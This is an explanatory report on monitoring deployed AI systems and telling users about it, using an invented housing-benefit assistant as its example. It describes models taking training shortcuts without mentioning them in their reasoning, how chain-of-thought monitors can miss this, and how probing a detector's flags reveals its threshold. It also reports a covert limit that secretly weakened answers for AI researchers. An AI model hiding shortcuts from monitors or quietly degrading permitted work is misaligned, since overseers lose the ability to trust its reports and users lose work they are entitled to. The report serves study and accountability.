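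This also affects how to read the results that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish from testing their agent monitors on synthetic attacks. GovAI would require evidence that such attacks resemble real ones, but AISI considers showing this an unsolved problem. A reader should therefore look for each company's account of how it made its test cases before comparing their figures.

Unlike a developer testing an unreleased model, the housing agency can base its planted cases on real mistakes. But it knows only the mistakes that its detector, staff or applicants noticed, and a test set made up of these will make the detector look better than it is. An experienced welfare adviser could help by inventing mistakes that nobody at the agency has seen.

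Outsiders can measure a detector's errors if they can run it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* presents two models that label text according to a written policy, and anyone can download them. If the agency used one of these and published its policy and settings, a university or welfare charity could test the detector on its own examples. This openness would be less advisable for a fraud detector, because fraudsters could use the same model to practise evading detection.

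Complaints come from outside the monitoring, which makes them a useful comparison. Suppose staff confirm 40 complaints about harmful advice in a month and find that the detector had already flagged 34 of those conversations. This suggests a recall of 85%, with an interval of 71% to 93%. Engineers can also study the other six conversations to learn what the detector fails to recognise.

Like employees' reports at OpenAI, complaints are probably mostly about obvious mistakes, which are also the easiest to detect, so the estimate tends to be too high. If the assistant wrongly tells a woman that she has no claim, she may believe it and not complain. Complaints may also arrive weeks later, after a refused application or a missed deadline.

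### A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record

Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A detector that reads it can sometimes find a cause that the answer doesn't show, such as the housing assistant's assumption that an applicant lived alone.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In one type of evaluation, the testers change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can find evidence in the reasoning that the change influenced the model. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned at greater length tended to be easier to monitor.

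The results were uneven, however. On one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the reasoning contained very little that helped the monitor. OpenAI calls most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and warns that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

Its charts use a score called G-mean², which multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The housing detector would score 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89 out of 1, although 92% of its flags are wrong. The score does not depend on how rare the problem is, so a deployer cannot use it to predict how many false alarms to expect.

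In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question after its answer, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". This improved monitoring, mainly because the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply; the reply alone helped less. The follow-up requires extra computation only when somebody asks it, so the housing agency could reserve such questions for flagged conversations.

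Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score in training without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

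Over the same run, words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. A detector that counted those words would have shown a large improvement as the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run is not enough to show how often models in production leave things out. But a deployer that buys a model usually cannot find out whether its developer made the same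 mistake.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a 2026 AISI study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

The housing agency should log the assistant's reasoning, if the vendor supplies it, and compare it with the tool calls. If the assistant writes that it has checked an applicant's income but the log contains no call that fetched her file, the missing call is better evidence of what happened than the reasoning is, provided that the log is complete. The model probably took any shortcut its reasoning mentions, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it took none.

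### A monitoring report that the agency could publish

A useful monitoring report gives the number of cases behind each figure and its uncertainty. The agency should define harmful advice and set its sampling plan before the month begins. Otherwise staff could stop sampling after a lucky run, or reclassify some mistakes as harmless after a bad one.

How often to report is a matter of judgement. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor, and how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring, among the open questions. A monthly report suits the housing assistant because 500 random reviews a day add up to a reasonably sized sample over a month. That takes about six full-time reviewers. A smaller agency could publish quarterly, but should still announce serious problems at once.

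The agency should not average the three estimates of recall in the example below, because each has a different weakness. The estimate from the random sample has the widest range, but it is the only one that allows for kinds of harm that nobody anticipated or complained about. Reviewers confirmed 89 harmful conversations a day, and the detector probably missed another 13, so this estimate of recall is 89 / (89 + 13) = 87%.

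*Housing-benefit assistant: monitoring report for June*

*Harmful advice means an answer that could cost an applicant money, a deadline or a home. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals unless the table gives another basis.*

| Figure | Result | Uncertainty and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,000,000 | Exact count from the web server, which is separate from the monitoring log |
| Coverage | The detector examined 2,970,000 (99.0%) | Exact count. A logging fault on 12 June lost the other 30,000, which probably included about 30 with harmful advice |
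| Flags | 32,343; staff reviewed all of them | Exact count |
| Precision | 2,673 flags were correct (8.3%) | About 5% to 12%, if all reviewer errors went the same way. Second reviewers disagreed on 10 of 500 flags |
| Missed cases | 2 in a random sample of 15,000 unflagged conversations, or about 13 a day | 2 to 47 a day; more if reviewers overlooked any |
| Recall, from the random sample | 87% | 65% to 98% |
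| Recall, from planted cases | 270 of 300 (90%) | 86% to 93% for mistakes like the planted ones; unknown for other kinds |
| Recall, from complaints | 34 of 40 (85%) | 71% to 93%; probably too high, because applicants notice obvious mistakes most easily |
| Delay | Half of the applicants in confirmed cases received a correction within 26 hours, and 95% within six days | Exact for confirmed cases. Applicants in missed cases received no correction |
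| Changes | New model snapshot on 9 June; same detector and threshold all month | The date of the new snapshot comes from the vendor, and the agency cannot check it |
| Not measured | Correct advice that applicants misunderstood; applicants who gave up on their claims | No estimate |

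## How much outsiders can see today

The agency's June report is an invented example. Outsiders can learn how a real AI company monitors its systems only from what the company publishes and what journalists and users notice. Researchers have tried to measure how much outsiders can learn from these sources. Because these studies use public information, a low score can mean either that a company monitors badly or that it monitors well but says little about it.

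### What developers disclose about monitoring

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 indicators, from training data to effects on society. A company earned one point for each item it disclosed in enough detail. The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The index is annual, but no newer edition had appeared by early December 2026.

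Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised their totals by almost ten points on average.

Seven of the 100 indicators are about monitoring after release. They cover:

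- a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in the model
- a procedure for outsiders to report flaws
- a published policy on legal action against people who test the model in good faith
- the disclosure of major security incidents
- the disclosure of misuse incidents
- cooperation with governments on evaluating the model
- a way for users to send feedback, with a public summary of what they send

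On average, companies earned 43% of these points:

| Points out of 7 | Company wrote its own report | Researchers compiled the report |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | IBM | |
| 6 | Writer | |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI | |
| 4 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| 3 | Google | Mistral |
| 2 | Meta | |
| 0 | | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

These indicators measure policies and reporting channels, not how well the monitoring works. A company could earn all seven points even if its detectors examined 1% of conversations and missed most of the problems in them. IBM earned a perfect score and may have excellent reporting channels, but it cannot see much of the use. It publishes the weights of the model that Wan and colleagues assessed, and it acknowledges that it lacks information from deployers about how they use its models.

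The four zeros are also less clear than they look. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 65% of the monitoring points, while the others earned 17%. Some of this gap arises because a company can use its report to publish information for the first time. To see how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require a company to have already released something, such as a list of changes to its model. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and those without averaged 3.5. Companies without their own reports therefore do seem less open, but the difference is smaller than in the total scores, where they scored about half as high as the others.

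Public information can also be hard to find. For each of the six companies, an AI search agent found material the researchers had overlooked on 8 to 17 indicators. The researchers added what was relevant before scoring, but a customer searching for an afternoon would probably miss much of it.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The researchers had made many indicators stricter, left only nine unchanged and added the whole group on monitoring, which has no earlier score for comparison. Companies did become less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the website of Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index.

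### What companies publish about enforcement

Companies say much more about what they forbid than about how they enforce those rules. All 13 developers publish their prohibited uses and say who may not use their models, which earns two of the five points that Wan and colleagues give for usage policies. Anthropic was the only company to earn all five. Meta earned only those two, with none for explaining how or how often it enforces its rules for Llama 4. It does publish enforcement statistics for its social networks, where it can see more of what people do than it can with a downloadable model.

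OpenAI has become less specific in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained that staff and automated classifiers looked for misuse, and that it responded with warnings, temporary suspensions and, in severe cases, bans. In the card for o3, a later model, Wan and colleagues found little more about handling misuse than a statement that the model can refuse to use its image generator. Readers of the o3 card can't tell whether OpenAI was still doing everything it had described for GPT-4.

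Information about appeals is even harder to compare. Earlier editions of the index included indicators for whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. In 2025 the researchers replaced these with indicators for how often companies enforce their policies and how the policies differ between regions. A company can now get full marks for its usage policy without telling suspended users how to appeal.

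Threat reports, such as Anthropic's, cover only selected cases, so they don't show what share of misuse a company catches. The total number of banned accounts doesn't show it either, because that number could double due to more misuse, a better detector or a lower threshold.

Figures on appeals are more useful, provided they are complete. Suppose the housing agency suspends 200 accounts in a year for suspected fraud. Forty applicants appeal and 30 of them win, so three quarters of the reviewed suspensions were wrong. If the agency reports only that it reversed 30 of 200 suspensions, a reader may conclude that the other 85% were correct, even though nobody reviewed 160 of them.

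Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, ten suspensions were right and 30 were wrong. The other 160 could all be right or all be wrong, so between 5% and 85% of the suspensions were correct. Some innocent people may not have appealed because they didn't know they could or had given up on the claim. The agency could narrow the range by having someone review a random sample of the 160.

### Silent updates

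A developer's test results help the housing agency only if they describe the model the agency is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how often outsiders can confirm this. A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. A provider can cause one without changing the model itself, by changing the standing instructions, a safety classifier or the rules for choosing which model answers. By this definition, the bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in 2025 would count as silent updates until Anthropic disclosed them.

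Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their models through an API. They used 29 questions and relied on public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered names in the API | 9 of 9 |
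| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot a general model name currently stands for | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 of 9 |
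| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", whereas the API offers dated snapshots, including one from 7 August 2025. The card does not specify which snapshot produced the results, so outsiders cannot use it to match them to a particular snapshot.

Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It says it evaluated the final, released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Even when a company names the snapshot it tested, customers have to trust that the API serves that snapshot with the same instructions and classifiers. Six of the nine companies also have contract terms that may deter outsiders from running their own tests.

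A simpler problem is that a general model name can refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, during which the model behind it changed over ten releases. DeepSeek documented these releases, but the name alone doesn't identify which one was used, so the housing agency's log needs to record the snapshot as well.

A test of a company's chatbot may not apply to other products built on its models. If a welfare charity finds that a vendor's chatbot gives wrong advice about rent arrears, it cannot tell whether the housing assistant, which uses the same vendor's API, runs on the same snapshot. The host may matter too, since Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect the answers, and of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall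 examined, only Together AI discloses it for each model.

Abraham and Bucknall measured whether outsiders could trace a change, not how many silent updates took place, and they stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Even so, customers are in the same position as the housing agency. The date of the new snapshot in its June report comes from the vendor, and the agency cannot check it.

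The scores should be treated with some caution. One person assigned them, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The paper also gives two different counts of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing models, four of nine in the text and three of nine in the score printed beside it.

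The total also depends on how the questions are weighted. A company can earn up to three points on each of three questions about how long it supports its models and how much notice it gives before retiring them, but only one point for letting outsiders match a response to an evaluation. It could therefore raise its total considerably with generous notice periods, even if outsiders still couldn't check which model they were using.

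### What is public about deployed agents

An AI agent can cause harm directly, for instance by changing the wrong file, before anyone has read its output. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, with 45 fields of public information for each as of 31 December 2025. The researchers found no information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240).

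Only four of the 30 agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The other 26 may still run on tested models, since nearly all of them use GPT, Claude or Gemini, and Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out information about the underlying model. But a test of the model alone doesn't cover the tools and permissions that the agent's maker adds. A model that gives sound advice about a benefit claim might still submit the wrong form once it has access to the applicant's account.

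Most of the agents also do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. If an applicant sent one to fill in her claim, the housing agency's log might record the agent as an ordinary visitor. Staff investigating a series of strange errors would then look for a confused person or a broken form rather than an AI agent.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour. They sent their findings to the companies and gave them four weeks to make corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They recorded "none" only where they could confirm that something was absent, and "none found" where they had found no information, so "none found" does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The index also excludes agents that companies use only internally and specialised ones such as the housing assistant.

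### What incident reports reveal

Even if companies disclose little, reports of failures might show whether anyone was monitoring their systems. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for signs of monitoring in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. From 1,365 records, they kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to the governance of deployed systems, excluding cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes.

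They then used software to search the reports and database entries for evidence that organisations had met various duties, including the EU AI Act's duty to keep monitoring high-risk systems after they go on the market. For 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of such monitoring. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had revealed the rest.

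Mumtaz and colleagues consider the difference between these two groups their most important finding. They rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, but only 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). They conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of compliance and may well contribute to it.

The comparison is partly circular, because compliance was rated using the detection method together with keywords about monitoring. An incident detected by a company's own monitoring therefore already had evidence of compliance before the groups were compared. Suppose two companies run identical detectors and the same fault appears at both. The first company's detector flags it, but a journalist reports the fault at the second an hour before the detector would have flagged it. The first company would probably be rated compliant, and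 the second might not.

Mumtaz and colleagues report that a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. That is true, but a test for chance cannot detect a difference that comes from how the researchers defined their categories. To avoid this, they would need to rate each organisation's monitoring without using information about who discovered the incident.

The 77.1% figure also needs care, because Mumtaz and colleagues count a lack of evidence of monitoring as non-compliance. A reporter writing about a man whom police arrested because of a faulty face match has little reason to describe the vendor's detectors. The vendor may have had none, or it may have had good ones and refused to comment. The researchers accept that missing evidence can have either cause, and for the EU's data protection law they put 92.2% of the relevant incidents in a separate category for insufficient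 evidence. They did not do the same for monitoring.

"Non-compliant" also does not mean that anyone broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after some of these incidents had happened. Mumtaz and colleagues did not check the keyword search against expert judgement, which they leave for future research. The search might, for example, count a spokesperson's promise to "monitor the situation" as evidence of monitoring. The study does show that people who read public reports of an AI failure can seldom tell whether the organisation was monitoring the system.

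A database compiled from news reports cannot show how often monitoring succeeds, because problems that a company finds and fixes early rarely become public. If a company's monitoring caught 90 of 100 problems before they did any harm, and the other ten were discovered by outsiders and reported in the news, the database would contain only those ten. The monitoring would appear to have caught nothing.

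Records from inside companies show a different pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. People reported 38.3% of those incidents, which would leave more than 60% to automated monitors. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the cloud incidents come from running a technical service and the people who reported them may have included the company's own staff.

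Some failures appear in neither kind of record. Sidhu and colleagues point out that organisations running an AI system may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people, and then depend on those people to report it. Applicants who believe the housing assistant's wrong advice are unlikely to report it, and no journalist would hear of the mistake.

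## Telling users what is watched and what it changes

An applicant cannot contest a blocked answer without knowing about the block, or decide what to type without knowing who may read it. An organisation can tell her about the monitoring and its effects before she uses the system, when monitoring changes the service she gets, and afterwards, when she wants to appeal or see her own record.

### Before use: recording, readers and retention

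Before people use an AI system, they should see a notice explaining what the organisation records, who may read those records and how long it keeps them. Users are most likely to be wrong about who may read them.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably don't know about the review. Reviewers also reportedly receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, such as her hobbies and background (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, 2026). That could be enough for an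 acquaintance to recognise her, even without a name.

OpenAI had partly disclosed human review. Its policy, as Tech Times UK also reports, allows a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers to see content for purposes that include improving its models. Users can opt out of having their content used to improve the models. But a user who reads "a limited number" may imagine a handful of engineers. The project is also separate from the teams that look for threats of harm, so a full notice would need to cover both kinds of review.

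Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it too uses human review to improve its models. Anthropic's *How do you handle GDPR and similar data protection laws?* states that, by default, employees cannot read consumer conversations unless users share them as feedback or staff need to review them to enforce the usage policy. Users can opt out of training, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes a clause under which Anthropic still uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, which a user who saw only the opt-out switch would not know.

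A provider can change its retention terms after an organisation has deployed its models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. The storage is meant to help detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Reviewers can read the stored text only through a controlled route, such as after a flag, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, and Anthropic later introduced an alternative that it describes as equal in privacy to zero retention.

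If the housing agency had told applicants that its vendor stored nothing, and then switched to one of these models on the 30-day terms, its unchanged notice would have become false. Whoever approves a change of model should therefore check the notice too.

### When monitoring changes the service

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Its example was a user showing signs of acute distress.

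*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, reports that an investigation on X revealed on 27 September that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. The router could switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that these topics went beyond acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported complaints from paying subscribers that they could not turn the routing off.

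OpenAI had therefore given general notice in advance but did not tell users when a switch happened. A user has to suspect a switch before she would ask about it. Even then, asking may not help much, because the router handles each message separately. Her question is a new, unemotional message, so the answer might name a different model from the one that replied a minute earlier.

Anthropic used both visible and invisible restrictions when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. If a detector flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, promised to tell users whenever this happened. But Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, according to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system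 card, Anthropic would also deliberately limit Fable's effectiveness on requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. This restriction was "not visible to the user".

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That average is a poor guide to the effect on an AI researcher whose work might trigger the restriction every day. She could have spent a week looking for the fault in her own code.

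Researchers and developers protested within hours of the release, and Anthropic soon apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current practice. When the model switches, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The user can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

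| Practice | Notice before use | Notice at the moment | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | A blog post, with acute distress as its example | None unless she asked | Ask which model was active |
| Fable 5's restriction on AI development, at launch | A paragraph in the system card | None | Nothing, unless she had read the card |
| Fable models, late 2026 | A help page that lists the categories | A notice, and a label naming the model | Edit, switch models or report a mistake |

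According to Anthropic's help page, the detectors check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the housing assistant ran on a model with these detectors, a hospital letter about a virus might trigger a block. The message telling the applicant about the block should therefore not suggest that she did something wrong.

Automatic switching is off by default for customers who build on the API. Until they set it up, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping along with the code 200, which normally means success in web software. Software that checks only the code could show the applicant an empty answer. The agency has to detect the block and write the notice itself.

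### Suspension and appeal

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several reasons for banning an account, including repeated violations of the company's usage policy. A user who disagrees can fill in a form, but only while logged in with the banned account. In *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, OpenAI asks for the user's and organisation's IDs and any relevant context.

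A user can supply relevant context only if she knows what she is accused of. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* relays a Tom's Hardware report about Belo, an Argentine startup that lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts. Belo described the notice as vague, and the report says the only way to appeal was a web form. Access returned after about 15 hours. The housing assistant would handle about 62,500 conversations in that time at its usual volume.

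A deployer can also face consequences for what its users type. According to an older Anthropic help page, *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, warnings for API customers are tied to violations across their entire account. A few abusive applicants could therefore put the whole service at risk, so the agency should arrange a named contact at the vendor in advance.

When the agency itself suspends an applicant, it should tell her which rule it applied, the date of the conversation and the deadline for appealing. It should also keep another way to claim open in the meantime, because someone who misses a month's rent when an appeal form goes unanswered could lose her home.

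### Referral to the police

Companies pass conversations to the authorities for different reasons, and a notice should distinguish between them. Some disclosures are made in response to a legal demand. In its transparency material for 2024, Anthropic describes handling government requests for content and other records, as well as emergency requests. It also reports known child abuse images to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports.

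Other disclosures depend on the company's own judgement, so users cannot infer them from a statement that the company "complies with the law". In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its reviewers could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. It also planned to notify parents with linked accounts when its system detected that their teenager was in acute distress.

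An organisation can say when it will refer a case without promising to catch every threat. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The agency's notice should say that staff "may" refer a case, unless they refer every such case they find.

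### The case against telling users more

On 11 June 2026, Anthropic defended its original choice to use an invisible safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false alarms. It expected more false alarms after making the safeguard visible, because it would have to keep the visible version hard to evade.

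Telling users whether they were flagged can help a fraudster work out a detector's threshold. Suppose a detector at the housing agency flags a claim if the applicant's stated income differs from her tax record by more than a secret amount between 0 and 1,000 euros. If the assistant immediately shows applicants whether their claims were flagged, a fraudster can test a difference of 500 euros, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After ten tries, she knows the threshold to within about one euro, since 1,000 / 2¹⁰ is about 0.98.

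The common compromise of publishing the categories but not the thresholds achieves little if people can try as often as they like. The agency also has to limit the number of attempts or delay the result. If each result takes a week, ten tries in a row take ten weeks, though someone with many stolen accounts could test several amounts at once. Anthropic instead makes probing more expensive by charging for some requests that its detectors block before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users can then be charged for false alarms too.

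But Anthropic's argument doesn't account for the mistakes that invisibility hides. Users who are mistakenly given a worse answer without being told usually can't report it, as they could a visible block. The company loses complaints that would help it count its mistakes, and outsiders can't check that there were "very few". Anthropic gave no figures for how many evaders the secrecy had stopped, or for how many more the visible version would let through.

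A benefits agency can block an answer or pass the question to a caseworker, but it should never secretly weaken advice, because an applicant may act on it.

The evasion argument applies only to detectors that watch applicants. Nobody gains by evading a detector for misquoted deadlines, so the agency can be much more open about that one:

| Detail | What applicants and the public get | What auditors get |
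|---|---|---|
| Kinds of problem the detectors look for | The full list, before use | The full list and the written policies |
| Settings of the wrong-advice detector | Everything | Everything |
| Settings of the fraud detector | Nothing that helps someone avoid it | Everything |
| A block, reroute or suspension | Immediate notice to the person affected | The log entry |
| A review that changed nothing | Dates and purpose, if the person asks | Every access |
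| Tricks that fraudsters used | A report once the agency has closed the gap | The case file, without delay |

Delayed publication works for the last of these, since the public loses little by learning of an old trick six months late. A suspension has to be disclosed sooner, because the applicant may have only a month to appeal. An auditor given fuller detail can confirm that the fraud detector works as the agency claims, but she checks only a sample and may never see the case of the woman it wrongly accused.

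A detailed notice may also discourage people who need help. Someone who reads that staff may see her messages and call the police might not mention that her partner hits her, or that she has thought about suicide. Vague wording might lead her to mention these things, but only by hiding what staff may do. Providers would do better to narrow what staff may do with such messages, state those limits plainly, and give the number of a confidential helpline beside the notice.

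When a system switches models, the wording of the notice also matters. A banner announcing that software has detected acute distress could embarrass or frighten the user. The notice could instead read "A different model answered this message" and link to the reason, so the user learns what changed without seeing a diagnosis on the screen.

### Wiretap and privacy claims

Undisclosed review can lead to lawsuits under laws written for telephone taps. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes the main ones. The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. Section 631 prohibits unauthorised interception of messages in transit, section 632 prohibits recording confidential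 communications without everyone's consent, and section 632.7 applies a similar rule to certain mobile and cordless calls.

These laws don't fit chatbots well, because a person who types to a chatbot is communicating with the company that runs it, and a claim of interception usually requires a third party who listened in. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman alleges that she called a restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed the call and kept her data to improve the company's models. She had heard that the call would be recorded, but she argues that this did not tell her an AI company would use it for its own purposes. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company did so.

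The complaint is about the gap between the policy on SoundHound's website and the sentence the caller heard. A better sentence would have closed that gap, so the complaint is not a reason for companies to publish less, though a cautious lawyer might read it that way. The housing agency would be safer if it named the vendor in the notice and barred it by contract from training on the conversations, which makes the vendor look more like the agency's tool than an eavesdropper.

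Several suits test how much a privacy policy can excuse. None of the three below had produced a reported ruling on whether the notice was adequate by early December 2026:

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed class action over ChatGPT reviewers, September 2026 | OpenAI misled users about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent | No ruling reported |
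| *Couture v. OpenAI*, May 2026 | Tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries to Meta and Google | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; no ruling reported |
| *Thele v. Google* | Google let its Gemini AI analyse private emails, chats and meetings without consent | Dismissed in July 2026 with leave to amend; the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint by 22 October |

Two ChatGPT users brought the first suit, and Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their claims. Cox's reporting supports the claim that contractors read conversations. The court has yet to rule on the separate question of whether users had consented.

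The complaint against OpenAI in *Couture* includes federal and Californian wiretap claims, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). OpenAI replies that the plaintiff accepted its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes it. If the court accepts this, a sentence in a long policy could defeat such claims even if few users read it. If it does not, companies will need notices that people actually see. In a similar case, *Lim v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff wants $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, according to Top Class Actions (2026). At $5,000 per violation, one violation each for 10,000 users would come to $50 million.

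The Gemini case was decided on standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show a concrete injury of their own, so the ruling does not show that Google's notice was adequate. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge found the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced. Being specific is difficult for anyone suing over hidden monitoring, because the best evidence of what the system read is usually in the company's log. Bleicher and Landis add that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction because they could switch the features off, which means an off switch protects the company as well as the user.

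In the European Union, organisations must give notice even when they do not rely on consent. Under Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collects personal data from someone must tell her its purposes and legal basis, the recipients or kinds of recipient, how long it will keep the data, and her rights. A public agency, for example, would normally rely on its public task instead of consent, but it would still owe her this notice. Article 14 sets similar duties for data about people who did not supply it themselves, such as a partner whom the applicant mentions. Exceptions apply, for instance where informing them would take disproportionate effort.

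Article 15 gives her a right to a copy of her data, normally within a month. The copy would usually include a flag on her conversation and a reviewer's note about her, although national law can restrict access to protect an investigation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Pankki S*, a case about a Finnish bank, that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but generally not which employees had done so. An agency that logs every access can answer such a request in minutes.

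### A notice for the housing-benefit assistant

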